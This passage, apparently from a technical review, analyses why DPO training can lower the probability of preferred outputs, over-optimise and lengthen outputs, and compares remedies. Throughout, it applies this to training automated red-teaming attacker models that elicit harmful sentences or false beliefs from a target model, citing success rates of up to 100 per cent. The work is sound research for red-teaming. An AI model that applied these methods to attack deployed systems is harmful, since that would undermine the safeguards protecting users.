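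Ren and Sutherland's measurements fit this account reasonably well. They trained Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs, and tracked winners, losers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these lost probability during DPO, while the most likely token at each position gained it. Summed over the winning response, the log probabilities of those most likely tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Those tokens don't form a response that the model would write, because the model predicted each one after the winner's actual words. The rise shows that the model's predictions had become more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may explain why some models start repeating phrases.

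*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that handle both images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives". These are losing responses on which the loss is already small, but which training still pushes down hard enough to do harm. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also extends the analysis, applying the framework to GRPO and deriving a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

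Ren and Sutherland argue that squeezing is worse with stored responses from people or other models, because the model being trained gives both the winner and the loser a low probability. Sampling pairs from that model should therefore help, but it is not enough. The refusal tests used each model's own responses, and refusal rates still fell sharply.

### Limited networks and the wrong penalty

Both mechanisms so far concern the steps of training. Gopalan and colleagues show that the best output's probability can fall even if training minimises the DPO loss exactly, because the network may be unable to represent the rewards behind the judge's choices, a problem called misspecification.

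Their example has three outputs, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start θ = 0, so each has a probability of one third. Raising A's probability in this model always lowers B's. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β = 2, θ reaches about 0.5, which gives A a probability of 51 per cent, B 19 and C 31. B has the highest reward and would win most of its comparisons, but its probability has fallen by almost half, and the average reward has dropped from 1 to 0.88.

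Gopalan and colleagues call this more extreme than displacement, because A overtakes B instead of both falling together. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the average reward. The example depends on an unbalanced dataset and a one-parameter model. Real networks have billions of parameters, so we can't tell from it how badly the limit affects them.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived. Let t be an output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of t · log t over outputs drawn from the reference model. The term t · log t is zero at t = 1, negative for smaller t, and lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Lowering an output's t from 1 towards 1/e therefore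 reduces its contribution to the penalty. Normally the resulting rise in other outputs' probabilities increases the penalty by more than this reduction. But the paper proves that the DPO loss can also be derived exactly from a penalty that covers only the outputs in the dataset.

The three bull questions show the difference:

| | KL penalty over all questions | KL penalty over the pair alone |
|---|---|---|
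| Winner falls | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| Winner rises | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The full penalty favours the outcome in which the winning prompt's probability rises, but a penalty applied only to the pair favours the outcome in which it falls. If some output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside, the best solution under the pair-only penalty cuts every output in the dataset to at most 37 per cent of its original probability. Pipano and colleagues consider this assumption mild, because a dataset usually contains only two of the enormous number of possible responses to a request.

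To prevent displacement, a penalty must have its minimum at t = 1 or above. The proof shows that this condition is necessary, but not that it is enough. The DPO loss also fits the ordinary penalty, so the result doesn't show that training will end at the displaced solution. It also doesn't describe the steps by which training would get there.

### The remedies and their costs

Displacement remains a problem, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a "critical issue". *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) directly compares several proposed remedies by training Pythia-410M, a small model, on 5,000 pairs of assistant responses. The figures are average changes in log probability, and the margin is the gap that opened between winning and losing responses.

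| Method | Winners | Unrelated outputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 | 14.5 |
| Imitation of both outputs, then DPO | −12.2 | −20.3 | 8.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 | 8.5 |

A change of −11.9 makes a typical winner about 150,000 times less likely. Cal-DPO adds a term that steers implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's own method, reduces the push on a loser once it has become improbable. The methods that protected winners also produced smaller margins. Less training alone may not explain the protection, because the second row has a similar margin and its winners fell as far as under plain DPO.

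That row tests a remedy from Ren and Sutherland, who first trained the model to imitate losers as well as winners, so that DPO would not push down outputs that were already improbable. In their own test, after four passes of DPO, this version won 69 per cent of comparisons against the standard one when ChatGPT judged and 60 per cent when Claude did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Mouiche and Bahi also found that the probability of unrelated outputs fell less, as intended, although the remedy did not help the winners.

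DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalises a falling winner directly:

loss = −log σ( β · [ margin − λ · max(0, −winner's log-ratio) ] )

The extra term is zero unless the winner has become less probable than it was under the reference model. With λ = 5, the loss is 0.790 if the probability of the winning bull question halves, which is worse than before training. If the probability doubles, the term doesn't change the loss of 0.616. However, λ is another setting to choose, and the term protects only winners in the dataset.

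Gopalan and colleagues used DPO-Positive as a baseline when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data. The model answered 25.4 per cent of questions correctly in MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, before this training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 32.6 per cent after DPO-Positive. In a separate test of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, DPO-Positive beat DPO in 8 of 12 comparisons. These results are decent evidence that DPO-Positive helps, but neither test measured the winners' probabilities.

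A simpler option is to add −λ · log p(winner) to the loss, so that the model learns to imitate the winner as well as prefer it to the loser. In the bull example, any λ above about 0.11 gives the displaced outcome a higher loss than no training. SLiC-HF, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues describe, combines a similar likelihood term with a ranking loss that becomes zero once the winner leads by a set amount. In the refusal tests, adding the term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals.

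Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates further by keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but beyond that refusal rates dropped again. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the data is practical when responses are easy to generate and label, but difficult when each label requires running an agent.

C2-DPO addresses this by constraining the pair. In one version, the sum of the two log probabilities must stay the same, so the winner's probability can't fall unless the loser's rises. For the bull questions at a margin of 1.61, this gives the winner a probability of 45 per cent and the loser 13 per cent. Asadi and colleagues proved that under such a constraint, the winner's probability must rise and the loser's must fall at the minimum of the loss. In practice, they only penalise breaking the constraint, which weakens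 the guarantee. They report better results than DPO on a general chat benchmark, with models of up to 13 billion parameters.

SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, replaces t · log t with (log t)² / 2, which has its minimum at t = 1. The loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β · [ (log t_w) / t_w − (log t_l) / t_l ] )

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the winner and the loser. It adds no settings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and winners still lost probability, but less than under DPO. Of the winners that fell during the first pass through the data, 99.6 per cent kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. Quality after one pass was about the same, and the advantage appeared only with longer training.

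Pipano and colleagues attribute the improvement to the division by t_w, which strengthens the effect of β on a winner whose probability has fallen. The same division applies to the loser, and this probably matters at least as much. At β = 0.1, if the loser falls to a tenth of its original probability and the winner's probability does not change, the SquaredPO loss is 0.095, while the DPO loss is 0.585. Pushing the loser down further can therefore reduce the SquaredPO loss much less than the DPO loss.

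In its formula, the winner's term (log t_w) / t_w is largest when t_w = e. The loss therefore favours raising the winner's probability only until it is about 2.7 times that under the reference model, and beyond that favours lowering it. This is a drawback for attackers, who often have to make a rare but effective prompt hundreds of times more common. They could do this over several rounds of training with a new reference model each time, but not in one round.

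### What this means for attackers

In these experiments, the winners whose probability fell were responses, summaries and single words from models in assistant-style training. The case that the same can happen to an attacker's winning prompts is mostly inference, starting from the fact that its winning and losing prompts often share most of their words. For example, Wang and colleagues paired rewrites of the same prompt, and Zhu and Yang paired rewrites with the same task, goal and style.

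Suppose the winning prompt is "Why do matadors wave a red cape to enrage the bull?" and the losing prompt is "Why do matadors wave a red cape to guide the bull?" Their first eight words are identical, so the probability of that opening is a factor in both and cancels out of the margin. If training makes the opening ten times less likely, both prompts become ten times less likely and the loss stays the same. The pair trains the attacker to choose "enrage" over "guide" after the opening, but doesn't train it to write the opening.

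Attackers do not necessarily show more displacement than assistants. Shared wording allows the winning prompt's probability to fall but doesn't cause the fall. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of differing words didn't predict displacement, but the CHES score did. Developers can calculate this score for an attacker's pairs by running the attacker once over the dataset, without querying the target. It is still unclear whether the score predicts displacement as well for adversarial prompts as it does for responses.

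The attacker model usually generates both prompts in each pair, so the losing prompts start out fairly probable and squeezing should be mild at first. It should get worse as training on the same pairs makes the losing prompts improbable, which is another reason to collect new pairs between rounds.

A fall in the winning prompt's probability isn't always bad for an attacker. Suppose the winner of a pair gets the target to repeat the false belief 4 per cent of the time and the loser 1 per cent. Ideally, both would lose probability to prompts that work better. An added likelihood term would instead train the attacker to write the 4 per cent prompt, and the C2-DPO constraint would also raise that prompt's probability. DPO-Positive would keep it from falling. These remedies make more sense for pairs in which the winner succeeded.

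Filtering out pairs with high CHES scores may also remove useful training data. In the refusal tests, pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have the highest scores. If pairs of failed prompts are as similar, filtering would remove many of the pairs that let DPO learn from seeds with no successes. Learning from those seeds is the main reason to use DPO for attackers.

There is little direct evidence from attackers, and it is ambiguous. Li and colleagues trained an attacker to elicit exact harmful sentences, and its results improved over several rounds of DPO. Since they measured prompts that the attacker wrote, any displacement at that stage must have been largely harmless. After too many rounds, performance could drop sharply and the attacker wrote gibberish. They also restricted sampling to the more probable tokens because this reduced unwanted characters. Both observations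 would be expected if probability were shifting to outputs outside the pairs, but Li and colleagues attribute the gibberish to a loss of variety in the training data, which is just as plausible.

Developers can check for displacement with almost no extra computation, because the program already computes each winner's log probability under the attacker and the reference model. They only need to record both values and compare them with the attack success rate. If the winners' log probabilities fall while success on new seeds rises, the probability is going to other prompts that work. If both fall, the attacker is losing good prompts without gaining useful ones.

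## Why can more DPO training make the model worse?

Over-optimisation is further training that raises a score while the quality it stands for gets worse. For an attacker, the score used to label the pairs might be the probability that the target gives to a stored wrong answer about bulls. The quality it stands for is how readily the target would mislead a user who asked the attacker's question.

DPO adds another gap because its loss uses only which prompt in each pair scored higher. The loss can therefore keep falling while the attacker's new prompts get worse, even by the score used to label the pairs. Both failures can show up as a falling attack success rate, but they need different remedies.

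### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation in RLHF by treating one reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against a smaller model's score, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

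gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

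Some error other than simple random noise must cause the fall in the gold score. For example, the reward model may overrate unusual outputs. To see why random noise isn't enough, suppose the smaller model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, the gold score then rises by half of any gain in the smaller model's score, so it rises more slowly but never drops.

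DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. With small values of β, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, or about 23,000 pairs. Win rates then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately.

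With 256 posts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small bumps in a single curve mean little. But the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes, and with a Gemma model on different data. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so its fit is weak evidence that the two declines have the same cause.

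A developer watching the usual training statistics would have missed the decline. Neither the DPO loss nor accuracy (the share of pairs the model ordered correctly) had much relation to the win rate. With IPO, accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both.

More recent work shows that the problem also affects larger, newer models. When Pipano and colleagues tested SquaredPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 2026, they also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's. Their tests included χPO, the chi-squared variant from Huang and colleagues.

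| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The fall under DPO is large and clear. The evidence for SquaredPO is weaker. A method that changed nothing would score 50 per cent, so the figures show that SquaredPO avoided damage, but not that it learned much from the extra training. Pipano and colleagues also used β = 0.01, which lets DPO move a long way from the reference model.

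Repeating the data did not harm Gao and colleagues' reward models in this way. Four passes over the same data instead of one left the eventual gold score unchanged, while four times as much data improved it substantially. One likely reason DPO differs is that training a reward model changes only its scores, whereas every DPO step also changes what the model writes.

### When one prompt always wins

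*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in DPO that appears when the judge always prefers the same prompt in a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the winning prompt then has an infinite reward lead. Dividing this lead by β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, still leaves it infinite, so the optimal model gives the losing prompt zero probability however large β is.

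Real training stops before reaching that point, but the loss has no minimum at which training would stop on its own. Once a pair's loss is small, cutting it by another factor of ten requires the odds between the two prompts to grow by a factor of about 10^(1/β), which is 100 at β = 0.5 and 10 billion at β = 0.1. β therefore affects how far the model moves for a given reduction in loss, but doesn't limit how far it can move in total.

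The judge doesn't have to be perfectly consistent for this to happen. If it would choose prompt A over prompt B 80 per cent of the time, there is still a 51 per cent chance that three comparisons all favour A, and a single comparison is always unanimous. In a large network, contradictory labels on similar pairs can limit the margin because the pairs share parameters, but such pairs may not exist.

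Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its reward model usually underfits the choices. The reward model scores the winning output higher by a large but finite margin, which the KL penalty can counteract. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this accidental protection. In a small test with three outputs, where A beat B and C, and B beat C, DPO gave nearly all the probability to A at every value of β tested.

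This flaw affects attackers whose training pairs come from a fixed score. Li and colleagues compared prompts by how probable each made the desired response under the target, and labelled the higher-scoring prompt the winner. Suppose the log probability of that response is −20.0 after question A and −20.1 after question B. B is about 90 per cent as likely as A to produce the response, but A wins every comparison between them, so the DPO optimum assigns B zero probability.

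Li and colleagues describe DPO as approximately maximising the average log probability of the desired response minus β times a KL divergence. For these two questions, that objective would multiply the odds of A over B by only e^(0.1/β), or 2.7 at β = 0.1. DPO would give the same result if A won 52.5 per cent of the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of 0.1, but not if a rule always picks A.

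Developers could restore it without querying the target again, because they already have both scores. For each pair, they would compute q = σ(score of winner − score of loser) and use

loss = −q · log σ( β · margin ) − (1 − q) · log σ( −β · margin )

This loss is lowest when β times the margin equals the score difference. Drawing the labels at random with probability q would have the same effect on average, but Gao and colleagues found that random labels gave noisier results when they trained reward models. Multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by the score gap, as Zhu and Yang did, reduces the influence of close pairs, but the loss for each of them still has no minimum at a finite margin.

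### What IPO fixes

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' solution, IPO, replaces the unbounded reward with the share of comparisons that an output wins against a randomly drawn competitor, which can't exceed 1. If there are only two questions and one always beats the other, the winner's share exceeds the loser's by 1/2, counting a comparison of a question with itself as half a win. Dividing this difference by β gives 1/(2β), the margin at which the IPO loss is zero.

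In the example of the two questions about the bull, the plain one starts at 80 per cent and the effective one at 20 per cent. If the effective question always wins, its share at the IPO optimum is 29 per cent at β = 1, 40 per cent at β = 0.5 and 97 per cent at β = 0.1. At the DPO optimum, its share is 100 per cent for all three values of β.

At the two larger values of β, the model still generates the losing question more often than the winning one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that, in general, a model with zero IPO loss still favours the loser if the reference model favours it by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds.

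When the same prompts appear in several pairs, IPO can't always reach its target margin for every pair. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all three margins can't equal the target of 5 at β = 0.1, because A's lead over C is the sum of the other two. The best solution is a margin of 3.3 for A over B and for B over C, which gives 6.7 for A over C. These margins reflect how often each prompt wins, not how large its advantage is. For a single pair, IPO uses the same target whether the log probabilities are −20.0 and −20.1 or −20 and −40. This fixed target keeps training from eliminating a slightly weaker prompt, but it also limits how far training can favour a much better one.

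In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, models trained with IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than those trained with DPO and were less prone to over-optimisation. The largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation, but the smaller ones still got worse with further training, so a finite margin does not prevent every kind of decline.

One reason is that IPO constrains only the margin, so each output's probability can still move far from its value under the reference model, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their appendix. If the data compare only two of three possible outputs, infinitely many models minimise the IPO loss, each giving the third output a different probability.

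### Outputs that no pair contains

When a pair of prompts loses probability, the DPO loss doesn't depend on where that probability goes, so it can end up on prompts the judge has never seen. Rafailov and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible outputs and two labels that rank the first two in opposite orders. If the reference model gives those two equal probability, a model that almost always writes the third output has the same minimal loss as one that writes each of the first two half the time.

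They also tested this with a small network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible paths. The network first learned to imitate three paths, then trained on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all moved substantial probability to paths outside the pair, with similar trends at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. One pair is an extreme case, and repeated DPO runs varied considerably, but the test shows that the behaviour isn't specific to language.

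Moving probability to unseen outputs isn't always harmful. In the summary experiments, win rates at first rose while the winners' log-ratios fell, which is a form of likelihood displacement. Win rates declined only after the log-ratios had fallen further. Early in training, the model may learn qualities that good summaries share and apply them to new summaries. Later it can exaggerate features that happened to distinguish the winners, such as length, although correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation.

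Huang and colleagues ask whether the decline is inevitable, because the pairs lack the necessary information, or whether DPO uses the information badly. Their answer is largely the second. They measure how well the reference model covers another model p by

C = average of p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x), over outputs drawn from p

A model that always writes the effective bull question, which the reference writes 20 per cent of the time, has C = 5. A model that always writes a prompt the reference writes once in a million times has C = 1,000,000, so the data contain almost no evidence of how good it is. With χPO, the number of pairs needed to match a good model grows with that model's own C. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the models that training could produce, and that C may be enormous.

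χPO achieves this by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. With t_w and t_l again standing for the winner's and loser's probabilities divided by their values under the reference model, the core of the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ (t_w + log t_w) − (t_l + log t_l) ] )

DPO uses only the logarithms of the probability ratios. Suppose β = 0.1, the loser's probability stays the same as under the reference model, and training has to bring the number inside σ up to 5. The winner must then become e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times as probable as under the reference model with DPO, but only about 47 times as probable with χPO. An error in the implicit reward of a rare output therefore changes how often the model writes it much less under χPO than under DPO.

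Huang and colleagues prove that this makes χPO robust to poor coverage, but they assume Bradley-Terry choices with rewards in a bounded range. When a fixed score labels the pairs, the higher-scoring prompt always wins. Under Bradley-Terry that would require an infinite difference in reward, so the guarantee does not cover such pairs. They also prove that no method can offer the same guarantee for arbitrary preferences. Adding an imitation term to DPO is simpler, but it does not provide the guarantee for general models, even under Bradley-Terry. The term may still be worth adding to counter displacement.

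Like SquaredPO, χPO makes it harder for an attacker to turn a rare prompt into a common one. At β = 0.1, making a prompt 1,000 times as probable requires a reward lead of about 100 over a prompt whose probability stays the same, compared with 0.7 under DPO. Lowering β or repeatedly resetting the reference model would make the change easier, but would also weaken the protection against unreliable rewards.

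### Too many rounds of attacker training

Li and colleagues found direct evidence from an attacker that too many rounds of DPO can make a model worse. With more rounds, the log probability of the exact harmful sentences the attacker was trying to elicit rose at first and could then drop sharply.

This log probability was also the score used to choose the winning prompts, so the drop means that minimising the DPO loss had stopped improving that score. This is different from over-optimisation in the strict sense, where the score improves while real quality falls.

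The best number of rounds varied. Li and colleagues ran DPO for up to 15 rounds and report these attackers:

| Attacker's size | Task | Rounds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Exact harmful sentences | 4 | 99% |
| 1 billion parameters | Exact harmful sentences | 10 | 100% |
| 8 billion parameters | Harmful requests | 7 | 100% |
| 1 billion parameters | Harmful requests | 7 | 84% |

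A developer who fixed the number of rounds from one of these runs could stop another too early or too late.

Li and colleagues blame the decline on a loss of variety, but their labelling rule may also have contributed. After seven rounds on harmful requests, the larger attacker's chosen prompts gave the desired opening an average probability of about 99.9 per cent. By then, many pairs may have contained two prompts that worked almost every time. The rule still labelled one the loser, and because the reference model was reset, the pair began the round with a weight of one half. DPO would then have made the attacker less likely to produce a prompt that worked.

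This explanation is an inference from the method, but it is easy to test. Developers could drop pairs with nearly equal scores, or use the loss with q above, and see whether the decline comes later. If it doesn't, the lack of variety is probably the larger cause.

### Fresh samples and early stopping

Sampling new pairs from the current attacker addresses the problem of unseen outputs. Suppose a useless prompt has grown to 10 per cent of the attacker's output but never appears in the offline dataset's pairs. If the attacker writes five new prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, about 2,500 of them will be that prompt, and it will lose most of its comparisons with prompts that work.

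Raheja and Pochhi explain that, in theory, online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best model, not every model that training might reach. DPO in rounds probably gains only part of this advantage. Li and colleagues drew new samples before every round and still saw a decline, so new samples alone are not enough. They also do not correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong prompts.

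Early stopping limits the damage whatever its cause, but developers need a reliable way to tell when the attacker has started to get worse. The training loss is a poor guide. A better test is to have the attacker write prompts for held-out seeds and run them on the target. Developers should repeat this test several times per epoch, because a single check at the end would have missed the best model in many of Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

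This need not take many responses from the target. With five prompts for each of 200 held-out seeds and one response per prompt, each check takes 1,000 responses. Ten checks take 10,000, or 8 per cent of the 125,000 that Diao and colleagues collected in each round.

The chosen version's measured success rate also tends to be higher than its true rate, because it was chosen for scoring well. Suppose 15 versions of an attacker each have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and a developer tests each on 50 seeds. If the measurement errors are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 62 per cent. The developer should therefore test the chosen attacker again on seeds not used to choose it.

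Testing on held-out seeds shows whether the attacker still does well by the labelling score, and would have exposed the decline that Li and colleagues saw. It can't detect strict over-optimisation if the same judge does the scoring, because that judge's errors will affect the new scores too. For that, the developer needs a second measure, such as human ratings or an unrelated judge on a sample of responses. If the original score rises while the second falls, the developer should go back to an earlier version and correct the labels before training further.

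Stopping early can also leave the attacker weak on difficult seeds. An attacker may reach its best average while still improving on goals where it started with almost no success, as it did with exact harmful sentences. Recording results separately for easy and difficult seeds would show whether further training still helps with the difficult ones. The developer could then keep two versions of the attacker.

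## Why do DPO models write longer outputs, and does this happen to attackers?

Models trained with DPO often write longer outputs without making them better, which is one form of over-optimisation. This has two causes. The labels may favour length, because people and judging models tend to pick the longer of two answers. The DPO loss also sums a log-ratio over every token, so an output's length affects its implicit reward. Nearly all the evidence comes from assistants and summarisers.

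### How the sum over tokens favours length

If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.05, a 40-token prompt gets a log-ratio of 2.0 and a 10-token prompt gets 0.5. At β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.05, even though each token changed by the same amount.

If the 40-token prompt is the winner, this uniform change gives the pair a margin of 1.5 and lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.621, although the attacker has learned nothing about why the winner worked. If the 10-token prompt is the winner, the margin is −1.5 and the loss rises to 0.771. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average loss rises slightly, to 0.696, so the sum alone does not push training towards long prompts. But if the longer prompt wins 60 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.681, so training can reduce the loss by making long prompts more likely.

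A model can become less likely to stop, although it can't make every token more probable. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of ending the text after each token, so its texts average 20 tokens. Halving that chance doubles the average to 40 tokens but raises the log probability of continuing by only log(0.975 / 0.95), or 0.026, per token.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, separated the effect of the loss from that of the labels. They took two sets of 27,000 response pairs from a public preference dataset, one in which the longer response won and one in which the shorter response won. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each set with both DPO and SamPO, their variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

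On the pairs where the preferred response was shorter, DPO cut the model's average score on five benchmarks from 49.7 to 40.6 per cent, while SamPO left it at 49.7. On the pairs where it was longer, the two methods scored almost the same. Both methods used the same labels, so the nine-point gap must come from the loss. This is good evidence that the loss is sensitive to length, but not that it always lengthens outputs, since the score fell when shorter responses were preferred.

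Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with longer winners contribute more to training because DPO overestimates the winners' rewards. This is only partly right, because although a longer winner adds more tokens to the gradient, its larger margin reduces the pair's weight.

### Longer answers from assistants and summarisers

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this problem in DPO, in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations with an assistant and on summaries of Reddit posts. The winners in the data were only slightly longer than the losers, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. The trained models' outputs were about twice as long as either, and were longer when β was smaller.

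On the conversations, outputs nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point. GPT-4 judged the outputs and tends to favour long answers, so some of the early gain may have come from length alone.

Park and colleagues attribute the longer outputs to errors in the implicit reward on text unlike the dataset. They found little or no relation between length and implicit reward on the dataset's responses, but on the trained models' outputs, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in implicit reward. The explanation is plausible, but some of this relation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. On text that the trained model writes, the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. The sum of the log-ratios therefore tends to grow with length in any model that training has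 changed, whether or not it has learned to favour long outputs.

These results are from 2024 and a small model, and not every later model behaves the same way. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers from 262 to 372 tokens but barely changed those of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which went from 421 to 422. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that DPO made the same Llama model's answers about 3 per cent shorter. Lu and colleagues attribute the stable length to the extensive training the model had already received. It also wrote long answers before DPO, so it may have had less to gain from writing more.

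More recent surveys still treat the problem as open. Liu and colleagues list length bias as a separate branch of DPO research, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026) ask why "all methods suffer from length hacking". "All" is too strong, given the Llama 3 results. The surveys show that researchers still worry about length, but they are poor evidence of how much it affects current models.

### Three remedies and their own biases

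The most direct remedy is a length penalty. Park and colleagues subtract α from the reward for every token and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ( β · margin + α · (winner's length − loser's length) )

The plus sign means that a longer winner's extra length already accounts for part of the judge's preference, so the margin doesn't have to grow as much. In the example above, a prompt that wins 60 per cent of the time has a reward lead of log 1.5 = 0.405, so without a penalty the best margin at β = 0.1 is 4.05. With α = 0.01, the 30 extra tokens account for 0.3 of that lead, and the best margin falls to 1.05. If α exceeds about 0.0135, the shorter prompt gains instead, although it loses more often. The penalty also has its own bias, because it is as large for a useful token as for padding.

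At the same β, the penalty shortened outputs without a statistically significant change in win rate. Park and colleagues also report gains of close to 20 per cent on conversations and 15 per cent on summaries when they compare runs with similar output lengths. In those comparisons, the penalised runs used a small β and the unpenalised runs used β = 0.5. This is good evidence that a penalty controls length with less loss in win rate than a large β, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

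SimPO averages over tokens instead of adding them up, and it drops the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β · [ average log p(winner) − average log p(loser) ] − γ )

Each average is the output's log probability divided by its number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the winner should lead. Meng and colleagues point out that longer texts usually have lower total log probabilities. If the reward were the total, training would have to inflate a long winner's token probabilities to put it ahead of a shorter loser. When they removed the averaging, their model wrote longer and worse text.

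Averaging log probability over tokens can still reward padding if the padding is predictable. If 10 tokens have an average log probability of −4, adding 30 tokens that average −1 raises the overall average to −1.75. Averaging also gives each token of a short output more influence. When pairs have equal weight, each token in a 10-token winner counts four times as much as each token in a 40-token winner. This may help to explain why replies were too short when Lu and colleagues used SimPO to train a Pythia model on conversations. The replies averaged only 15 tokens, and the model answered "Sure!" where the preferred reply offered to give the user some links.

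SamPO keeps the reference model. For the longer output, it adds up the log-ratios of only a random sample of tokens, as many as the shorter output has. If every token's log-ratio is 0.05, a 10-token prompt and a 40-token prompt both get 0.5, so the margin is zero. On average, SamPO's margin equals the shorter length times the difference between the two outputs' average log-ratios per token, so it is a noisy form of averaging. It can undervalue a long prompt that works because of a few words. If a 40-token winner's whole advantage over a 10-token loser comes from one token, the sample will leave out that token three times in four.

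Lu and colleagues compared the remedies on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the win rates below are corrected for length.

| Method | Tulu 2: tokens | Tulu 2: win rate | Llama 3: tokens | Llama 3: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 | 10.0% | 421 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% | 422 | 23.2% |
| DPO with length penalty | 250 | 13.4% | 377 | 27.4% |
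| SimPO | 336 | 7.8% | 375 | 31.3% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% | 375 | 32.0% |

SamPO had the best win rate on both models, but Tulu 2's answers still grew by 29 per cent with it. In a separate test on Reddit summaries, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's (70 tokens against 54). SimPO's poor result on Tulu 2 may be partly due to its settings. The comparison kept most settings the same for every method, and Meng and colleagues found that tuning them was crucial.

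*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a fourth approach, changing how DPO computes the likelihood of a long output. It reports answers 10 to 40 per cent shorter than with earlier methods, and better performance.

### Do attackers write longer prompts?

Length affects an attacker's labels differently from an assistant's. The judge usually reads the target's response, so a bias towards long answers doesn't directly favour long prompts. But a longer prompt may work better. For example, several sentences of background in a question about bullfighting could make the false belief that red angers bulls seem more natural. If so, a label that prefers the longer prompt is correct, and the attacker should learn to write more. Long prompts still make it harder for developers to work out which part caused the failure, and ordinary users may seldom type anything similar.

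The sum over tokens affects both attackers and assistants. It should matter less when both prompts in a pair are rewrites of similar length, and more when the attacker writes freely from a seed. Training in rounds might lengthen outputs further. When Lu and colleagues updated the reference model during DPO, outputs were longer than with a fixed reference in three of four experiments, though in one of these the difference was only four tokens.

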